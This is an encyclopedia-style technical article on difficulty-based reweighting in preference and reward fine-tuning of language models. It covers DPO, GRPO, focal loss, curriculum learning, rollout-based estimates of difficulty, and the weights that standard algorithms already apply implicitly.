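# Difficulty-based reweighting in preference and reward fine-tuning of language models

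## Reward-driven fine-tuning, focal loss and curriculum learning

Difficulty-based reweighting is a family of techniques for fine-tuning language models. These techniques weight each training example's contribution to the update according to how well the model already handles it, usually so that examples the model learns slowly count for more. Computer-vision researchers had earlier devised focal loss, which shrinks the contribution of easy examples. Curriculum learning, a separate tradition, orders examples from easy to hard. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups adapted these ideas to fine-tuning language models on preferences or rewards.

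Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then usually fine-tune it on demonstrations of good answers. In the next stage, reward-driven fine-tuning, an algorithm uses feedback on which responses are better to make those responses more probable. Most difficulty-weighting methods modify one of two such algorithms, direct preference optimisation (DPO) or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

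### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses to it, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Developers like this format because comparing two answers is often easier than writing an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). To train on comparisons, researchers need a link between "this one is better" and a number. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward $r$, and makes the chance of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

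$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half of their comparisons. A response whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is three points higher wins 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change these percentages, which DPO exploits.

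A reward model is a network that learns these scores. It is typically a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, and it is trained to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is then trained to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty, which is $\beta$ times the language model's KL divergence from a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the language model from before this stage. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty matters because the reward model's scores are accurate only for text similar to its training data.

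RLHF therefore needs a second trained network and a loop of sampling. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the motive for doing without: a reliable reward model is hard to train, and a poor one can spoil everything downstream. Rafailov and colleagues removed it with a short piece of algebra. For any reward function, the model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form,

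$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability a model gives to response $y$ and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The sum $Z(x)$ is expensive even to estimate, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

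$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = u(y_w) - u(y_l), \qquad u(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $u(y)$ is its implied reward for a response $y$, and the margin $m$ is the implied reward for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as effective as existing methods, including RLHF with a learned reward model.

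The DPO loss is $-\log p$, where $p = \sigma(m)$ is the probability that the model's implied rewards assign to the recorded preference. An ordinary classifier has the same loss, which is why focal loss, a technique from image recognition, can carry over to DPO. When training starts from the reference model, the margin $m$ is zero and $p$ is 0.5 for every pair, so pairs become easy or hard, as measured by $p$, only as training proceeds.

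### Groups of rollouts and GRPO

Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas reinforcement learning samples new responses from the model as it changes. A rollout is a complete response sampled for a prompt during training, and the algorithm has to determine whether to make each rollout more likely. The absolute reward is not enough to determine this, because 0.6 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, trains a separate value model to predict the expected reward, and that model is typically about as large as the language model.

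GRPO replaces the value model with a comparison among siblings. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, scores each one, and computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

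When there is one reward per response, every token in rollout $i$ receives the same advantage. Training raises the probability of those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, which limits how far a single update can move the model, and adds the KL penalty directly to the loss.

If a group has eight rollouts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, which is the group's estimate of the prompt's success rate. The standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes no reward signal even though the model generated eight full responses. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt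 counts, so GRPO weights prompts by difficulty even without an added weighting term.

GRPO needs a fairly large group of samples per prompt for the group's average to be informative. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes GRPO as often using far more samples per prompt than PPO for this reason, while saving memory by not needing a value model. The original GRPO experiment used 64 rollouts per question on about 144,000 school and competition mathematics questions. Its rewards came from a learned reward model, which was trained on labels from a rule that checked correctness. Later work often drops the learned model and uses the rule directly.

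### Where the reward comes from

The algorithms above accept any number as a reward, but the source of that number matters a good deal for difficulty weighting. The oldest source in this setting is preferences, from people or from other AI systems. Much published research on "human preferences" relies on AI labels. In *FocalPO*, for instance, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one model on comparisons judged by GPT-4 and another on comparisons judged by a reward model called ArmoRM. An improvement there shows that a model learned the AI judge's ordering better, which is only indirect evidence that it serves people better.

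A rubric splits quality into separately scored criteria, such as fluency or following the requested format. A language model acting as judge scores each response on each criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used such scores to extend reinforcement learning to medical and scientific questions where no program can check the answer. Compared with baselines in which a judge gives one overall rating, their best variant achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

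GRPO needs a single reward per rollout, so the scores on different criteria must be combined. This step is called scalarisation, and it is usually a weighted sum with fixed weights. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version. The judge scores rollouts in pairs on every criterion, typically out of 10. Each rollout's scores are still summed with fixed weights, but the difference between the two totals is then converted to a win or a loss, and a clear win or loss counts double. A rollout's reward is its tally against all the others in its group.

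The third source is an automatic check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the simplest form, in which the reward is 1 if the response matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is used mainly for mathematics and programming. Much of the evidence on difficulty weighting comes from this setting and does not necessarily apply to preference data. A low success rate on a mathematics problem with a sound answer key means that the problem is hard for the model. When a model ranks two answers differently from the preference label, the model may be wrong, but the label may also be wrong, or the answers may be about equally good.

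### Focal loss

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) addresses the imbalance between background and objects in training one-stage object detectors. Such a detector classifies roughly 100,000 candidate locations in each image as object or background. Background locations can outnumber objects by on the order of 1,000 to 1, and most of them are easy to recognise. The standard loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Each easy location has a small but nonzero loss, and together these losses can outweigh the few large, informative ones.

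Detectors already had ways to cope. Some sampled locations to a fixed ratio, such as three background patches per object. Others trained only on the hardest examples, or gave the rare class a larger constant weight. The constant weight distinguishes objects from background but takes no account of whether an example is easy or hard. Lin and colleagues instead multiplied the loss by a factor that falls as the model becomes confident in the right answer:

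$$\text{FL}(p) = -(1-p)^{\gamma} \log p$$

The multiplier $(1-p)^\gamma$ is the focal factor. When $\gamma = 0$, it equals 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. A larger $\gamma$ suppresses easy examples more strongly. The best setting in their experiments was $\gamma = 2$, which gives the following values (with natural logarithms).

| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy | Focal factor | Focal loss |
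| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 (easy) | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.00105 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 (hard) | 2.303 | 0.81 | 1.865 |

The hard example's loss is about 22 times the easy one's under cross-entropy and about 1,770 times under focal loss. With a thousand easy examples and one hard one, the easy examples contribute 105 to the total cross-entropy loss and the hard one contributes 2.3, so the easy examples make up nearly 98% of the total. The focal factor reduces the easy examples' combined loss to 1.05, which is less than the 1.87 from the single hard example.

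No entry in the focal column is larger than the cross-entropy entry beside it, because the focal factor never exceeds 1. Focal loss scales down every example, easy ones the most, so hard examples gain weight only relative to easy ones. Using the factor in another algorithm also makes the updates smaller overall, and a fair test has to separate that effect from the effect of shifting weight toward hard examples.

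RetinaNet, an object detector trained with focal loss, reached an average precision of 39.1 on the COCO benchmark. It beat all earlier detectors, including slower two-stage designs that filter out most of the background first. Other loss functions with similarly shaped curves did about equally well, so the exact formula was not essential.

The method assumes that hard examples deserve attention. Statisticians have long used "robust" losses to reduce the influence of examples with large errors, which they assume are outliers. Lin and colleagues state that focal loss does the opposite. A mislabelled example looks exactly like a hard one because the model keeps giving the recorded label a low probability. The focal factor therefore leaves its loss nearly unchanged while shrinking the loss on easier examples.

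### Curriculum and self-paced learning

Curriculum learning starts from the observation that schools teach arithmetic before calculus. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, turned this into a definition. Let $P(z)$ be the distribution of examples that the learner should eventually master, and let $\lambda$ run from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. At each stage an example $z$ has a weight $W_\lambda(z)$ between 0 and 1, and the learner trains on

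$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\, P(z).$$

The sequence is a curriculum if the training distribution's diversity, measured by its entropy, keeps rising and no example's weight ever falls. At the end, every weight is 1. In the simplest case, the learner starts with a small set of easy examples, and the set grows until it contains every training example.

In one experiment, they trained a small neural network to classify images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The curriculum began with squares, circles and equilateral triangles and then switched to the full variety. Over 20 random starts, the best results came from spending half of the 256 training passes on the easy shapes. To check whether the curriculum network did better only because it had seen more images, they trained another network on both sets mixed together from the start. It did significantly worse than the curriculum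 network.

Their language experiment, which is closer to the present subject, used word frequency as the measure of difficulty. A network learned to score the next word in five-word windows from Wikipedia. Training began with windows containing only the 5,000 most frequent words, then expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 and so on up to 20,000. The average log-rank of the correct word ended at 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it, a small but statistically significant difference.

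In both experiments, a person decided in advance which examples were easy. In *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (2010), Kumar, Packer and Koller argued that such a ranking is rarely available, and that what is easy for a person may not be easy for the algorithm. They instead used the learner's current loss to measure difficulty. In each round, the learner trains only on examples whose loss is below a threshold $1/K$. The first round includes more than half of the examples, and $K$ then shrinks by a factor of 1.3 per round, which raises the threshold until every example is included.

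In classifying DNA sequences for five proteins, self-paced learning changed the test error by less than a percentage point for four of them. For the fifth, it cut the error from 35.4% to 30.8%, because the ordinary algorithm had become stuck in a poor solution. This fits Bengio and colleagues' hypothesis that a curriculum steers training towards solutions that generalise better. Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020), in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, summarise the wider evidence on whether curricula help as "yes, but not always".

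### Hard first or easy first

Focal loss favours hard examples from the first step, whereas curriculum learning begins with easy ones. By definition, an example's weight in a curriculum can never fall, so easy examples keep their full weight to the end, although their share of the total shrinks as harder examples are added. Focal loss instead reduces an example's weight towards zero as the model masters it.

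Experiments have not produced a general winner. Wang and colleagues report studies of machine translation in which a reversed curriculum, hardest first, sometimes beat every other schedule. The rule of thumb in their survey is that easy-first training suits noisy labels and very difficult targets, and hard-first training suits clean data. Zhou and Wu (2021), in *Which Samples Should be Learned First*, offer a formula that explains why both can succeed. If $d$ is an example's difficulty, the ideal weight is

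$$w^*(d) = \frac{p_{\text{opt}}(d)}{p_{\text{train}}(d)},$$

the ratio between how common that difficulty ought to be in training and how common it actually is. A dataset with too many easy examples calls for hard-first weights, and one overloaded with hard examples calls for the reverse. Two further patterns follow, one that favours the middle and one that favours both ends. The catch, which the authors acknowledge, is that the numerator is nearly impossible to know for a real task. The formula is better at explaining a success afterwards than at choosing a weight beforehand.

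The weighting can also shift between easy and hard examples during training. *A Mathematical Foundation for Robust Machine Learning based on Bias-Variance Trade-off* (2021) combines focal loss and self-paced learning in a single weighting function, one version of which favours easy examples early and hard ones late. Earlier, Bengio and colleagues (2009) had suggested that a learner concentrate on examples at the frontier of its abilities, "neither too easy nor too hard". GRPO does this roughly, because when the model always or never solves a prompt, all its sampled answers get the same reward, their advantages are zero, and the prompt adds nothing to the policy gradient.

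### Four levels of weighting

In preference and reward training there is more than one kind of "example", and a weight can act at four levels.

The smallest unit to reweight is the preference pair. Liu and colleagues multiply the DPO loss for each pair by $p^\gamma$, which gives less weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. This reverses the focal loss factor, so the dispute over whether to emphasise easy or hard examples extends to preference tuning. They chose this weighting because earlier work had found that DPO rarely corrects wrongly ranked pairs, even though its gradient already emphasises them.

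Reweighting can also apply to a prompt and its whole group of rollouts. *F-GRPO* (2026) multiplies the advantage of every rollout from a prompt by the same focal factor, a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the model already does well on that prompt. Within the group, the advantages keep their signs and relative sizes, so only the prompt's influence relative to other prompts changes.

Weights on a criterion, or on an objective (a separately measured reward such as accuracy or brevity), act before the final reward is computed. Huang and colleagues estimate each criterion's saturation, meaning how close the strongest rollouts in the group come to its maximum score. They then shift weight towards criteria with more headroom and keep the total weight constant. This can reverse the ranking of two responses to the same prompt, which a prompt weight cannot do. For example, a polished response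 that ignores a decisive instruction may win under fixed weights but lose once fluency counts for less.

The largest unit is the task, a family of prompts with its own dataset and reward function. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, with rewards for correct answers on three reasoning tasks, Countdown, Zebra and ARC. The model was strongest on Countdown, so the method shifted training effort to the other two. Worst-task accuracy, the lowest of the three, rose well above that of the baselines and reached set thresholds in half as many steps. Average accuracy also improved, but of two reweighting strengths, the stronger gave better worst-task accuracy and the weaker gave a better average.

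## How difficulty is measured, and the weights that standard methods already apply

When an automatic check gives each response a reward of 0 or 1, as in nearly all the experiments below, the usual measure of a prompt's difficulty is its success rate $p$, the chance that a new rollout from the current model is correct. Developers can't observe $p$ directly, so they either attach a fixed difficulty label to each prompt before training or estimate $p$ from samples as the model changes.

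### Fixed labels and running estimates

Some difficulty labels come from people, such as the levels 1 to 5 in MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Others come from sampling the starting model several times on each prompt and storing the share of correct answers. Neither kind requires further computation once training has begun, but neither is updated as the model changes. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tracked 1,495 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset through one GRPO run, with 32 rollouts per problem at each checkpoint. The success rates of individual problems changed a lot, often rising and then falling, while the ranking of the whole set stayed fairly stable. A fixed label is therefore more reliable for comparing the difficulty of two prompts than for identifying prompts that the model currently solves half the time. For the same reason, a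 curriculum built from the starting success rates can become outdated during training.

The most accurate alternative is to sample every candidate prompt again before each step. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) reports that this added 45 to 48 hours of computation in its test. *FADE* (2026) lists the options that need less computation: models that predict difficulty from the prompt's text, and trackers that reuse the rewards from each prompt's earlier rollouts. *DARE* (2026) compared several estimators with the current failure rate while training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Neither the failure rate from a prompt's previous group nor the entropy of the model's responses was reliable throughout training. This finding favors the replacement estimator that *DARE* proposes.

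*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether fresher difficulty estimates are worth having, with every method allowed the same number of generated tokens. One method predicted each prompt's success rate from the model's internal state and trained mainly on prompts with predictions nearest 1/2. It raised accuracy on MATH problems by 1.7 percentage points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with no significant gain for four other small models on the same pool of problems. Selecting prompts by MATH's own difficulty levels produced no gain. Estimating difficulty from the current model therefore seems to help, but only a little.

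### How much eight rollouts reveal

Suppose a group has $N$ rollouts (the $G$ in GRPO's formula) and $X$ of them are correct. The estimate $\hat p = X/N$ equals $p$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. A single estimate is very unreliable for a hard prompt. With $p = 0.05$ and $N = 8$, all eight rollouts fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. Exactly one succeeds 28% of the time, and two or more succeed about 6% of the time. The estimate is either 0 or at least 0.125, and a prompt that the model could learn from usually looks impossible. By symmetry, a prompt with $p = 0.95$ looks mastered 66% of the time, because all eight rollouts succeed. At $p = 0.05$, it takes 59 rollouts to bring the chance of seeing no success below 5%.

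Some studies label prompts as hard or easy from only a few rollouts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* classes a prompt as hard if all eight rollouts fail and easy if all eight succeed. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested how well such labels reproduce, using 1,023 MATH prompts and a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They called a prompt hard if its success rate was at most 0.1. With 8 to 16 rollouts per prompt, two independently drawn sets of hard prompts overlapped by only 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 means identical sets. Reaching 0.90 would take a projected 242 rollouts per prompt. Most of the disagreement came from sampling. At 32 rollouts, the hard sets from two evaluations of the same model overlapped by 0.80, compared with 0.75 for separately trained models.

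They challenged an earlier finding that some hard prompts are "unlearnable" even though the model occasionally solves them. The model did improve on those prompts, at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones. The procedure that selected them had also excluded 218 prompts that earned no reward in training, and the model later solved 116 of these at least once in 128 attempts. Extra rollouts reduce the noise if they are all pooled into one estimate, but combining yes-or-no labels from separate runs changes which prompts are selected. From the same five runs, one rule for combining labels selected 74 prompts and another selected 228.

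A further distortion comes from groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these silent groups, because GRPO draws no gradient from them. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the remaining groups, the estimate is on average too high when $p$ is below 1/2 and too low when $p$ is above it. This selection bias arises because a hard prompt produces a usable group only when at least one rollout succeeds. For $p = 0.05$ and eight rollouts, the usable groups have an average estimate of 0.15, three times the true rate.

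The lowest estimate a usable group can give is $1/N$, so it always overestimates the success rate of a prompt with $p < 1/N$. Correct rollouts then get too little credit. In the example, the advantage of a correct rollout before division by the standard deviation is at most $1 - 1/8 = 0.875$, whereas the true success rate would give 0.95. The division rescales this error but doesn't remove it. Yang and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased over all groups, including silent ones. In practice, the bias therefore matters most for methods that compute a difficulty weight from the $\hat p$ of a usable group, because that weight will be too small for the hardest prompts.

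### The weights inside the standard updates

The success rate already affects training before anyone adds a difficulty weight. To see how, let $s_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ be the change in the model's parameters that most increases the probability of rollout $i$. Let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the averages of $s_i$ over the correct and the wrong rollouts. Without division by the standard deviation, a correct rollout has advantage $1 - \hat p$ and a wrong one has $-\hat p$. Correct rollouts make up a share $\hat p$ of the group, so the prompt's update is

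$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (r_i - \hat p)\, s_i = \hat p(1-\hat p)\,\bar s_+ - (1-\hat p)\,\hat p\,\bar s_- = \hat p(1-\hat p)\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-).$$

The bracket points towards the correct rollouts and away from the wrong ones, and the factor in front of it is the effective weight. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$ for 0/1 rewards, so the effective weight becomes $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. Bay and Yearick prove that this result is exact for any group size if clipping, the KL penalty and the reuse of old rollouts are ignored.

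Two other common algorithms don't divide by the standard deviation. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group, which is the same as subtracting the whole group's average and multiplying by the constant $N/(N-1)$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which drops GRPO's divisions by the standard deviation and by response length. Both algorithms therefore have the effective weight $\hat p(1-\hat p)$. In a group of eight, the success rates in this table correspond to one, four and seven correct rollouts.

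| Success rate | RLOO and Dr. GRPO: $p(1-p)$ | GRPO: $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/8 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 7/8 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| Weight at 1/8 or 7/8 as a share of the weight at 1/2 | 44% | 66% |

A change in learning rate can cancel the difference in overall size between the columns, so they are best compared by the last row. All three algorithms give the most weight to prompts that the model solves about half the time and treat very easy and very hard prompts alike, though GRPO's weight falls off less steeply. The size of the update also depends on the length of $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$, which varies between prompts.

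Bay and Yearick applied these weights to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates from 64 rollouts of Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, problems with a success rate below 0.1 or above 0.9 would receive 24.7% of the total weight under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO.

### Silent groups

With realistic group sizes, the difference between the two algorithms is much smaller. A group is silent with probability

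$$p^N + (1-p)^N.$$

With eight rollouts, the probability that all receive the same reward, leaving the group with no gradient, is 0.8% for $p = 0.5$, 66% for $p = 0.05$ and 92% for $p = 0.99$. Averaged over many groups, RLOO's weight is exactly proportional to $p(1-p)$, because the groups with mixed rewards make up for those without. GRPO's average weight falls short of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, especially at extreme values of $p$. With groups of eight, it is 54% of the large-group value at $p = 0.05$ and 93% at $p = 0.5$. A prompt with $p = 0.05$ therefore gets about 25% of the weight of a prompt with $p = 0.5$ under GRPO, compared with 44% in the large-group limit and 19% under RLOO. Most of the extra weight that the large-group formula predicts GRPO will give extreme prompts is absent at the group sizes people use.

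On Big-Math, the formula implies that 44% of groups are silent with 8 rollouts, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. Bay and Yearick call 11.2% of the problems irreducibly silent because Llama solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. That label is too strong, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 64 attempts more than half the time.

The silent share tends to grow during training because $p$, and therefore $p^N$, approaches 1 as the model masters a prompt. Prompts that the model had never solved produce silent groups less often once it begins to solve them, but the effect of mastery eventually outweighs this. In a GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight, *EP-GRPO* (2026) recorded silent groups in 53.6% of steps early on, 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. On such steps only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on the model. The problem also occurs outside mathematics.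 *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that about 40% of groups were silent during training of a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a simulated household environment.

Bay and Yearick reproduced the growth in a simulation of 6,000 prompts. They represented each prompt by a single adjustable number that set its success rate, with starting values drawn from the Big-Math distribution. Over 150 steps with groups of eight, the silent share rose towards 100% and closely matched the formula ($R^2 = 0.999$). This is unsurprising, because the simulation draws its rewards exactly as the formula assumes. The simulation also treats prompts as independent, whereas in a real model learning one prompt changes the others. GRPO raised the hardest quarter of prompts to an average success rate of 0.99, against 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. Faster learning may explain part of that gap, since GRPO's raw weights are larger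 at every difficulty.

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling to discard silent groups, in which the answers are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50 when dynamic sampling was added as the last of several changes. The share of prompts whose sampled answers were all correct kept rising during training.

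*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter discards most groups from hard prompts, which biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty. Plain GRPO already has this bias, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the reward gradient. Filtering enlarges the average update and reduces its noise, but it does not change how much one prompt counts, on average, relative to another. *Reinforce-Ada* instead gives harder prompts more rollouts, which makes usable groups more likely.

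Filtering also wastes compute, since the model has already generated the rollouts that DAPO discards. When Singh and colleagues counted those tokens against the budget, dynamic sampling ended 1.8 points below plain GRPO on small Qwen3 models. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because a few very long responses take up most of the generation time. Both can be right, because filtering makes each update more useful, and whether that outweighs the extra rollouts depends on how much time or compute they take.

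### Weights as a choice of objective

Choosing an effective weight amounts to choosing what the algorithm maximises. Averaged over many groups, RLOO's update is the gradient of the success rate, $\nabla_\theta\, p$, so RLOO maximises the average of $p$ over prompts. Dr. GRPO does the same. With large groups, GRPO's update is that gradient divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Since

$$\frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},$$

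GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, call such a function a surrogate reward. They also show how to derive an update from a surrogate reward, by choosing any smooth function $F(p)$ and multiplying RLOO's update by the derivative $F'(\hat p)$.

The two objectives weight gains in success rate differently. Raising a prompt's success rate from 0.45 to 0.55 adds 0.10 to $p$ and 0.20 to GRPO's objective, $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Raising a harder prompt's success rate from 0.05 to 0.15 also adds 0.10 to $p$, but it adds 0.34 to GRPO's objective, about 1.7 times as much as the first gain.

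Whether this is desirable is unclear. Davis and Recht (2025) derive the same function in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and see no reason to prefer it to plain $p$. Both functions rise with $p$, so they agree when there is only one question, and a flexible enough model would maximise either by answering every question correctly. They differ in how they trade off performance on different questions during training, which is hard to predict. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026) point out in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that no such surrogate exists for rewards other than 0 and 1, so the argument does not carry over directly to rubric scores.

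The distinction between an update and an objective also explains why papers seem to disagree about GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticises it for giving very easy and very hard questions too much weight, while Heckel and colleagues say it gives them too little. *DARO* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025), whose method learns its weights during training, lists GRPO's weight as 1 at every difficulty. All three statements are correct, because the weight multiplies something different in each case.

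| What the weight multiplies | RLOO and Dr. GRPO | GRPO | GRPO at $p$ = 1/8, 1/2, 7/8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The direction $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ (effective weight) | $p(1-p)$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.33, 0.50, 0.33 |
| The gradient of the success rate | 1 | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.02, 2.00, 3.02 |
| GRPO's own update | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In every row, GRPO's weight is Dr. GRPO's divided by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO gives very easy and very hard prompts less weight than prompts of medium difficulty, but more than Dr. GRPO gives them. On the scale of Zhou and colleagues, DAPO's weight is 1 for a mixed group and 0 for a silent one, so its effective weight matches GRPO's for every group it keeps. *DisCO* (2025) shows that Dr. GRPO's weight still depends on difficulty without the division by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, because the factor $p(1-p)$ remains.

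Training therefore cannot weight all difficulties equally in both its objective and its effective weights. In RLOO's objective, every percentage point of success counts equally, but its effective weight at $p = 1/8$ is less than half of that at $p = 1/2$. Heckel and colleagues also define a scheme, Uniform-R, that divides by $p(1-p)$ so that every mixed group has an effective weight of 1. By Davis and Recht's analysis, its objective is close to the log-odds of success, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, in which a small gain at $p = 0.05$ counts about five times as much as the same gain at $p = 0.5$.

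A new difficulty weight multiplies the one a method already applies. With $\gamma = 1$, a focal factor changes GRPO's effective weight to $(1-p)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.29 at $p = 1/8$, 0.25 at $p = 1/2$ and 0.04 at $p = 7/8$. The peak moves from $p = 1/2$ to $p = 1/4$, mostly because easy prompts lose weight. The hardest prompts gain almost nothing, because the product still falls to zero as $p$ does. When all rollouts in a group receive the same reward, their advantages are zero, and no multiplier can change that. Learning from the hardest prompts requires either more rollouts or a rule, such as Linear-R's, that assigns nonzero advantages when every rollout is wrong.

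## Weighting preference pairs

In DPO, as in GRPO, any new difficulty weight multiplies one that the algorithm already applies. For a preference pair, $p$ again stands for $\sigma(m)$, the model's probability for the recorded preference. The derivative of $\sigma(m)$ is $p(1-p)$, so the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta m = -(1-p)\,\beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

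Each DPO step makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one and weights the pair by $1-p$, apart from the constant $\beta$. A pair with $p = 0.1$ counts nine times as much as a pair with $p = 0.9$, so DPO emphasises misranked pairs even without a focal factor. Cross-entropy in an image classifier likewise emphasises misclassified images, and focal loss adds a second factor of the same kind.

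The gradient widens the gap between the two responses but may not make the preferred one more probable. Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, trained a speech model to prefer real recordings over its own output. In their direct comparison of training objectives, DPO lowered the likelihood of every expert recording they tested. The gap can still grow if the rejected response loses probability faster than the preferred one.

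### Pairs that DPO leaves misranked

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested whether DPO corrects the pairs a model ranks wrongly. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's human-labelled comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when validation loss reached its minimum. Until then, the loss fell mostly because margins grew on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

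Chen and colleagues count a pair as misranked if the model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. DPO's weight depends instead on the implied reward, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. Since $p$ starts at 0.5 for every pair, a pair gets no extra weight at first, however badly the reference model ranks it. Liu and colleagues motivate FocalPO by saying that DPO emphasises misranked pairs but still fails to correct them. This treats the pairs DPO emphasises, which have a negative implied reward margin, as the same as those Chen and colleagues counted, which are misranked by likelihood.

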